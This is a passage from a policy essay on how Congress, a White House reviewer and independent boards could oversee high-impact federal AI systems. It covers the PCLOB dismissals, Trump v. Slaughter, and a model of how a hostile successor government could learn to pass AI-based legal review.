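The department might later want to extend the system to fraud in benefit claims and connect it to the benefits agency's files. Each agency would have collected its own data lawfully, and the software might need only a small change. Under O'Keefe's proposal, this would still count as a new use and need a vote, because people who applied for benefits would now be under criminal investigation by default.

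### A new AI office for Congress

Few members of Congress could evaluate such a request without help. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, with staff who could test systems themselves and check the quality of tests run by agencies and outside companies. The office would have secure computers and cleared staff for classified systems, and members of Congress could go there to try a prototype.

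The office would have separate majority and minority staffs, plus some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would be protected. O'Keefe doesn't want Congress to depend on technical bodies in the executive branch, which answer to the president who made the request. GAO and the Congressional Research Service already advise Congress, but O'Keefe thinks approving deployments would require a dedicated organization.

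Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. The office gave all members the same nonpartisan analysis, according to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, which supports reviving or replacing it. Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, have introduced a bill to bring it back. The old office assessed the likely effects of technologies such as new energy sources. The proposed office would also judge particular products before a vote, which is closer to a committee staff's review of a nominee.

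Members are more likely to act on advice from partisan staff they chose themselves, and each party's staff has a reason to look for what the other missed. But the two staffs could produce conflicting test results, and members would then believe whichever suited them. It would be better for the shared staff to run the tests and publish one set of figures, and for the party staffs to argue over what the figures meant. In the mortgage example, both parties would accept that 1% of honest applicants were flagged but could disagree about whether that was tolerable.

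As a smaller first step, Congress could place at least one staffer or fellow with hands-on AI experience on each committee that authorizes or funds agencies' work, as the Partnership for Public Service recommends. One person couldn't test a large system, but could notice that a department had reported the system's accuracy without reporting how many innocent people the system flagged.

### Keeping Congress informed after approval

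After approving a system, Congress would need to know whether the agency was keeping to the terms of its approval. Some ways of finding out already exist, and others are only ideas.

| Method | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yearly inventories of AI uses | Required by law until 2027 |
| Notices of waivers for autonomous weapons | Required by law |
| Live updates from an AI system to a committee | A research question |
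| AI that reports abuses to Congress | A research question |
| AI that complies with a subpoena automatically | A research question |
| AI that helps staff search agency records | The technology exists; wider use in oversight is a proposal |

O'Keefe and colleagues raise the three research questions but do not propose designs. They expect AI to strengthen the president more than Congress, partly because the executive branch has more work to automate and is led by one person. Better information for Congress would offset some of that advantage.

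Live updates are the easiest of the three to build, at least for systems that already produce regular figures. The benefits agency's software could send its weekly error count to a committee as well as to the inspector general. But if all 445 high-impact uses in the federal inventory sent a weekly report, Congress would receive more than 23,000 a year and probably read very few. Notices sent only when a system crossed its agreed limit would be more useful. If each system had an alarm like the benefits system's, Congress would receive about 77 false alarms a year, which a small staff could follow up.

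A live feed could include false figures, so an inspector general would still need to recheck some of the cases.

An AI system that reported abuses would have to recognize them, which is much harder than counting errors. The mortgage-fraud system might alert Congress that an investigator had searched for a senator's name, when the search was legitimate because the senator was a victim of identity theft. If investigators made 50,000 searches a year and the system wrongly reported 1% of them, congressional staff would receive 500 false accusations, some with private or classified details. Someone could also provoke a false alert to damage a rival. Designers could reduce these risks by limiting alerts to clear violations, such as a search without a supervisor's approval, and sending the details to a few staff with security clearances.

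Human whistleblowers can explain what they saw and answer questions, so Congress should protect them whether or not it gets automatic alerts. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill, would protect workers who report AI security vulnerabilities, AI-related violations of federal law or failures to respond to serious AI dangers. According to Asterisk, a worker could go to federal court if the Labor Department took more than 180 days to decide a retaliation complaint. The bill may not protect an engineer who reported that version 2.4 misread pay stubs, because the engineer would have to reasonably believe that the fault broke federal law or met one of the bill's other tests.

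Automatic compliance with subpoenas would run into disputes over what Congress may see. Officials can claim that a document is privileged, and software shouldn't send it to Congress before anyone has heard the claim. The system could still preserve everything the subpoena covers and give both sides a list of it. This would stop an agency from deleting logs while the lawyers negotiated.

AI that helps staff read records is much closer to practical use. Caputo thinks current systems for searching, summarizing and classifying documents could do the basic work, once tested for that purpose. If the benefits agency sent a committee 40,000 pages, a staffer could ask when wrong denials first exceeded the limit and which officials received the report. The software would point to the relevant pages, and the staffer would read them before accusing anyone. Staff could first test the software by asking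 about events whose dates they already knew. An investigator would still have to interview the people involved about anything missing from the records.

### Gridlock, delay and military secrets

O'Keefe accepts that giving a polarized and unpopular Congress more technical work could slow the government down. Under a default ban, a deadlock in Congress would block useful AI as well as dangerous AI. But letting agencies go ahead during a deadlock would leave Congress with little influence over the systems most likely to be abused. Waiting is better for a system that searches the whole population for crimes, though the case for a default ban weakens as the ban covers more uses.

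Congress could reduce the delay by guaranteeing a vote within, say, 90 days of a complete request, or by adding approvals to the annual defense bill. The defense bill would provide a reliable deadline but less scrutiny, because members would also be voting on thousands of other provisions. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether AI could help Congress negotiate and draft laws faster. That might save some time, but members usually block a bill because they oppose it, and better drafting would not change that.

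Asterisk argues more broadly for sharing power over AI, because laws that depend on a cooperative president stop working when the president changes. It concedes that shared power can also slow a good administration. Supporters of the approval process should therefore be willing to accept it under a president they like.

Secrecy makes approval harder in intelligence and military work. Congress could copy the rule on autonomous weapons waivers by requiring a public notice that a system exists and a classified annex for cleared members and staff. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an AI auditor could examine a secret system and report problems without revealing sensitive information. Even if one could, informing only cleared members and staff is a weak check. Members of the intelligence committees knew for years that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but Congress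 changed the program only after Edward Snowden told the public in 2013. The public notice should at least state what kind of people the system targets and whether it operates inside the United States.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and make rules for them, and O'Keefe points out that early Congresses decided the number of troops and even their daily rations. A president might still argue that Congress can't control military AI because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Congress would have a strong case for restricting the use of military AI against people in the United States, the military use on O'Keefe's list. Requiring a vote before a commander could use a new system in the middle of a battle would be much harder to defend, both legally and practically.

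Congress could let the president use an unapproved system in an emergency, with notice to Congress within 48 hours and a limit of 60 days after that notice. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets the same periods for sending troops into hostilities. Presidents have interpreted that law narrowly to avoid its deadline, so Congress would need to define an emergency carefully and bar repeated extensions. It should also require a plan for continuing the work without the system once the 60 days end. Otherwise the deadline could cause the sudden shutdown that worried the appeals court in the Anthropic case.

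## Central reviewers and independent boards when the government changes

Congress could vote on only a handful of AI systems, so most of the 445 high-impact uses in the federal inventory would need some other outside check. Two existing bodies could serve as models, an office that reviews major regulations for the president and a small board that examines secret surveillance programs. A new body based on either would have to keep working after an election brought in officials who disliked it, and a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 made that harder.

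### A White House office for AI systems

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is part of OMB. Since 1981, presidents have required agencies to send it their most important draft rules before issuing them. The modern process is based on a 1993 executive order, which covers several kinds of rules, including those likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. OIRA normally has up to 90 days to respond. It can ask for changes or return the rule with a letter explaining why, and an agency that disagrees can take the dispute to the president.

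No office has this power over AI systems, and even OMB learns of waivers only after agencies grant them. A president could change this with an executive order. The order would require an agency to send the reviewer the system dossier, the test results, the independent reviewer's comments and the signed acceptance of risk before launching a high-impact system. The agency could not launch the system until the reviewer approved it, with or without conditions.

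A dollar threshold would work badly for AI. A face-matching tool used on 2,000 people a year might never cost anyone $100 million, but a false match could get an innocent person arrested. A threshold based on the number of people affected and the harm a mistake could do would work better. For example, agencies might have to submit any system that makes or recommends more than 100,000 decisions a year about income or health care, and any system that can lead to an arrest, whatever its size. The benefits system, with about a million claims a year, would qualify. Agencies should also have to submit every decision to remove the high-impact label, or they could avoid review by relabeling the system.

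If each of the 445 uses took one person two weeks to review, the office would need about 20 full-time staff. Reviewing four material updates a year to each system, at 20 hours apiece, would double that. OIRA has had roughly 50 people for all federal regulation, so the job is feasible but not small. An agency should always be able to return to an earlier, tested version without the reviewer's approval. If the agency had been forced in week 10 to wait 90 days to restore version 2.3, about 7,700 more people would have lost their benefits.

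The bigger problem is that the office's reviewers would answer to the president and would be unlikely to block a system the president wanted. The next president could abolish the office with a signature, or keep it and use it to approve systems that an agency's lawyers had resisted.

In 2018 New York City set up a task force of officials and outside experts to recommend how to oversee the automated systems its agencies used. Some of the outside experts complained publicly that the city would not tell them which systems those were, and the task force's final report in 2019 did not list them. The mayor then created an algorithms officer by executive order. A new mayor took office in January 2022 and moved the officer's staff into a larger technology office, and a year later state auditors found that the city had no effective framework for governing AI. A separate city law, which does not depend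 on a mayor's order, still requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether the government's efforts against terrorism respect privacy and civil liberties. Congress created it in 2004, after the commission on the September 11 attacks recommended it, and moved it out of the White House in 2007. The president appoints its five members, and the Senate confirms them, for six-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party.

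The board cannot stop a program. Its members and staff hold security clearances, and the law entitles them to see agency records and interview agency employees. To get documents from a company, the board has to ask the attorney general to issue a subpoena. It reports to Congress and the president at least twice a year and must publish as much as it can without revealing secrets.

Its best-known report, from January 2014, covered the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Three of the five members concluded that the law did not authorize the program. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. In another report later in 2014, however, the board found that a different program, aimed at foreigners abroad, was largely lawful,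 and it recommended narrower changes.

The board deserves some of the credit for the 2015 law, along with Edward Snowden's disclosures and a federal appeals court's ruling against the program. The board got its first full-time chair only days before Snowden's disclosures, so nobody can know whether it would have exposed the program by itself. It clearly added a judgment about whether the program worked, from people who had seen the classified evidence. A board overseeing AI could do the same for a secret system that picks targets for investigation. It would need a mandate that extends beyond terrorism and staff who could test the software.

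### The dismissals and the lawsuit

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, so the board lacked a quorum and could not start new projects, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. The board had also lacked a quorum from early 2017 until late 2018.

Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In their *Complaint* (2025), they argued that members could not give Congress candid advice if criticizing the executive branch might cost them their jobs. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful. In July, the D.C. Circuit put that ruling on hold in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) while the government appealed.

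The appeals court pointed out that the law creating the board contains no words restricting the president's power to remove its members. Courts have occasionally read such a restriction into a law, but only for bodies that decide cases, and this board only analyzes and advises. LeBlanc and Felten reasonably argued that the 2004 law said members served at the president's pleasure, and that Congress deleted those words in 2007. But the deletion did not meet the appeals court's requirement of "very clear and explicit language".

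Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that the court then postponed the appeal until the Supreme Court decided a related case. The appeal was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James urged the court to side with the dismissed members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026). An AI board with the same legal wording could lose most of its members on a new president's first day, and reinstating them could take longer than the system they were reviewing stays in use.

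### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

The related case was about the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. By statute, the president could remove its commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

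In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld the law protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission from being dismissed without cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices struck down that protection and overruled whatever remained of the earlier case. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the commission makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. He reasoned that these are executive powers, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be free to dismiss the people who use them.

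The ruling leaves boards in place, and Congress can still require several members, fixed terms and public reports, but it can no longer stop a president from dismissing members who exercise executive power. Members of at least eight agencies had sued over their removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. A federal appeals court had allowed the dismissal of one of them, Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear her case, as Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter* reported.

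The justices left three kinds of body for later cases, including the Federal Reserve, which has its own historical roots, and specialized courts such as the Tax Court. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that, on the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court also ruled for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, because the administration had not let her argue her case before dismissing her. The vote was 5–4, and she keeps her job while the lawsuit continues, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

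The third exception is the useful one for AI oversight. The majority noted that some offices have powers only "of an investigative and informative nature", which may count as helping Congress legislate. A board that inspects AI systems and publishes its findings might fit that description, but one that could block a launch almost certainly would not. The justices did not decide whether Congress may protect members of an investigative board from dismissal. Lower courts are still working out how far the ruling reaches. In November 2026 an appeals court panel considered removals at two small boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

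### For and against presidential control

Roberts's main practical argument is that if one elected person is in charge, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Suppose an independent board refused to approve version 2.5, the update that would halve the benefits system's wrongful denials. Voters could do nothing about it, because they did not choose the board and the president could not remove it.

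Roberts also argued that independent agencies are not free of politics, because protecting officials from the president tends to give Congress more influence over them. In support, he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent.

In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the majority had turned the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws". This concern applies especially to an overseer of government AI, whose job is to report when the executive branch breaks its own rules, because a president who can dismiss the overseer can usually prevent the report.

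Each side is right about a different power. Presidential control makes sense for the power to block a benefits system, because voters should be able to remove whoever decides whether it runs. It makes much less sense for the power to inform, because a board that only publishes error rates can't stop anyone from using version 2.5, and its reports would help voters decide whom to blame. Roberts's worry that independence helps Congress is also a weak objection to a body that exists to inform Congress.

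*Slaughter* makes it clearer who is responsible, but that is only part of what Caputo calls scrutability. Voters may know that the president is responsible for the benefits system without knowing that the system got worse in week 10.

### Placing the reviewer under Congress, or dividing the job

The president can't control a body that belongs to Congress, but such a body can't have executive powers. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), which concerned the head of GAO, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not put an official it can remove in charge of carrying out a law. So GAO, or the proposed congressional AI office, could test version 2.4 and publish the result, but a law letting either one switch the system off would be unconstitutional.

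| Where the reviewer sits | Who can dismiss its leaders | Can it block a system? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House office | The president | Yes | It won't resist the president |
| Independent board in the executive branch | The president, unless courts protect boards that only investigate | Yes, but then the president can almost certainly dismiss its members | Empty seats can stop its work |
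| Body under Congress | Congress | No | Agencies may refuse it records |

No body in the table has both the power to stop a system and independence from the president, which is a good reason to divide the job. A White House office would approve launches. The agency would send the same file, on the same day, to a body under Congress, which would test some of the systems and publish its findings. A statute would specify when an agency must act without waiting for either body. If the law required the benefits agency to restore the last tested version whenever wrongful denials stayed above 4% for two weeks, a judge would have a specific duty to enforce.

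Dividing the job has drawbacks, because agencies would answer questions from two offices and each office might assume that the other was watching. The statute should therefore name the official who must act on a warning. Congress would also have to settle the dispute over records, because a reviewer under Congress that depends on agencies' goodwill would have the same trouble GAO has had since 2025.

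For a board inside the executive branch, Congress could at least explicitly protect members from dismissal, which would answer the D.C. Circuit's objection. It could also let career staff keep publishing routine figures when the board has no quorum. A president who dismissed all five members would then stop new investigations but not publication of the monthly error rates. Career staff in inspector general offices have kept working in much this way since January 2025, though a determined president could pressure them too.

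### Peterson's model of a hostile successor

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, uses a mathematical model to argue that some kinds of checking could help a later government abuse its power. This challenges the assumption behind all these designs that more checking makes government safer.

The model has three stages. First, lawmakers and agencies set up safeguards that change slowly, such as separate duties, access controls and appeals. Next, under pressure to save money and time, agencies adopt AI together with procedures for reviewing what it does. Finally, a new executive inherits all of this. With some probability, the new executive is an autocrat who wants to weaken the limits on executive power.

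Autocrats can break the law openly and hope that nobody stops them, or they can look for harmful actions that pass review, which Peterson calls "within-form" erosion. The second approach is possible because the legality of many actions is disputed, but review procedures must still either pass each one or flag it for delay, revision or blocking. Peterson calls the line between these two outcomes the "alignment surface".

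AI makes that line sharper. An AI system might give a proposed action a score of 0.83 for compliance with the law, but officials can't act on a score until they choose a cutoff. An agency could pass everything above 0.8, flag everything below 0.5 and send the rest to staff. If 30% of proposals go to staff, they have 300 to read in a week with 1,000 proposals and 3,000 in a week with 10,000. To reduce that load, the agency narrows the middle band and lets the cutoffs decide more cases. In the model, agencies that use AI on a larger scale therefore also have to standardize their review.

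Suppose a new administration wants to cut benefits in cities that voted against it. A draft rule that names the cities is flagged, and so is one that lists their postal codes. A third draft requires a document from the applicant's landlord, which tenants in those cities can rarely get, and it passes. Officials have learned something from each rejection about which rules will be flagged. In an older bureaucracy, they would have needed many people to go along with the plan, any of whom might have refused or told a reporter.

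### The point at which the line becomes dangerous

If nothing else makes the government vulnerable, the chance that a hostile successor finds at least one harmful action that passes review is

p = 1 − (1 − ρψ)ᴹᴺ

Here N is the number of places in government where officials can try drafts, and M is the number of drafts they can try at each. The chance that a draft passes review and does real damage is ρ, and the chance that it then survives long enough to matter is ψ. Standardized review raises ρ because officials learn more from each attempt.

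Suppose a successor government's officials can try 20 drafts at each of 50 decision points, or 1,000 drafts in all. If one draft in 1,000 is harmful and passes, and half of those survive, each draft has a one in 2,000 chance of succeeding, but the officials have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

Peterson defines a threshold by choosing a level of risk, p̄, that a country should not exceed. The successor's chance stays at or below that level as long as

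μ₀ + Nν ≤ −ln(1 − p̄)

where μ₀ is the vulnerability that exists without standardized AI review and ν is what each decision point adds. For a limit of 20%, the right-hand side is about 0.22. In the example μ₀ is zero and each decision point adds about 0.01, so the government crosses the threshold at the 23rd. Nobody would notice anything special about the 23rd, since each expansion of AI would look as reasonable as the one before.

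### How better records can come with more risk

The total risk combines both kinds of abuse:

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)(1 − p)

F₀ is the chance that open lawbreaking succeeds. Peterson uses a number s, from 0 to 1, to represent how far an agency has turned its review into fixed criteria and records. Raising s lowers F₀, because auditors can see violations. It also raises p, because insiders can predict what will pass. Each further increase in s lowers F₀ by less, since the early reforms catch the most blatant abuses.

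The table uses invented numbers in a form that Peterson suggests in an appendix, with F₀ = 0.4e^(−4s) and p = 1 − e^(−0.05 − 0.5s). The percentages apply only if an autocrat takes office.

| s | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 18% | 28% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 30% | 32% |
| 1 | 1% | 42% | 43% |

The risk is lowest when s is about 0.32. Above that, each reform helps a future autocrat more than it helps the auditors, and an agency with fully codified review faces about as much risk as one with no codified review.

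The risk rises because reforms usually combine auditability, which lets overseers trace what officials did, with standardization, which lets insiders predict what will pass. When Peterson models them separately, auditability always lowers the risk and standardization always raises it, so he does not conclude that governments should keep fewer records. An agency with complete records (s = 1 for auditability) but only moderately standardized review (s = 0.3) would have a total risk of 19%, lower than any row in the table.

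### What the model assumes

Peterson did not estimate any of these quantities from data, and nobody knows whether ρ is one in 1,000 or one in a million. At one in a million, the 39% in the example falls to 0.05%. The model shows that more checking can backfire under certain conditions, but it can't show that American agencies meet those conditions.

The formulas treat decision points as independent, but agencies often share the same software, so a trick that works in one may work in others, which would make the danger greater. The main model also assumes that codification does not settle many of the disputed legal questions. Peterson acknowledges that the reversal in the table can disappear if clear rules shrink the gray area fast enough. This seriously limits how far the result applies to benefits, where a precise rule on proof of income leaves officials less room for abuse than a vague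 one.

The model also leaves out most of what human staff do, although some officials would help an autocrat and others would resist.

Peterson makes testable predictions. One is that, after a change of government, officials will win approval for more publicly disputed actions where AI review is widespread and its criteria are stable. This effect should be weaker where AI only advises or where few insiders see the review's feedback. Another is that governments that expanded AI during a crisis will later undo only part of the expansion, because procedures become harder to rebuild as they grow.

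### Remedies, and who would enforce them

Peterson draws three main remedies from the model. The first is to limit how many drafts political officials can submit. In the example with 50 decision points, cutting the limit from 20 drafts to two reduces the successor's chance from 39% to 5%. The second is to separate the people who evaluate a proposal from those who carry it out, so that officials can't easily use the feedback to improve their next attempt. The third is to let people challenge harmful actions and get them reversed quickly. If one in ten such actions survived instead of half, the chance would fall to about 10%, even with 20 drafts.

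The benefits agency could check changes to its rules and its model without treating claimants less consistently. It would log every draft, including abandoned ones, and send the log to the inspector general. An auditor who saw the drafts with city names and postal codes would read the landlord rule very differently. Staff from outside the program would also examine a random sample of the approved changes.

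The model also shows a weakness in some proposals for continuing oversight. If an agency treats any shift of more than two percentage points as a material model change, a hostile official knows that a shift of 1.9 points will pass. Comparing each version with the last fully reviewed one stops officials from adding up small shifts, but not from aiming one shift at an unpopular group. If courts defer to audits, a successor could use a passed audit to defend the system in court. A central reviewer that used the same test for every agency would make this weakness worse, because officials would have to learn only one test.

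These are reasons to keep part of each review unpredictable, with random samples and test cases that the program's officials never see. Fixed limits are still worth keeping, because they caught version 2.4 and a claimant's lawyer can enforce them.

Peterson assumes that a successor inherits the safeguards and can't immediately change them, and leaves their weakening over time to later work. After *Slaughter*, that assumption seems too optimistic for safeguards inside the executive branch. A new president can replace the head of a review office on the first day, and the new head can raise the limit on drafts the next day. The safeguards most likely to last are statutory ones that courts can enforce and copies of the log that Congress already holds.
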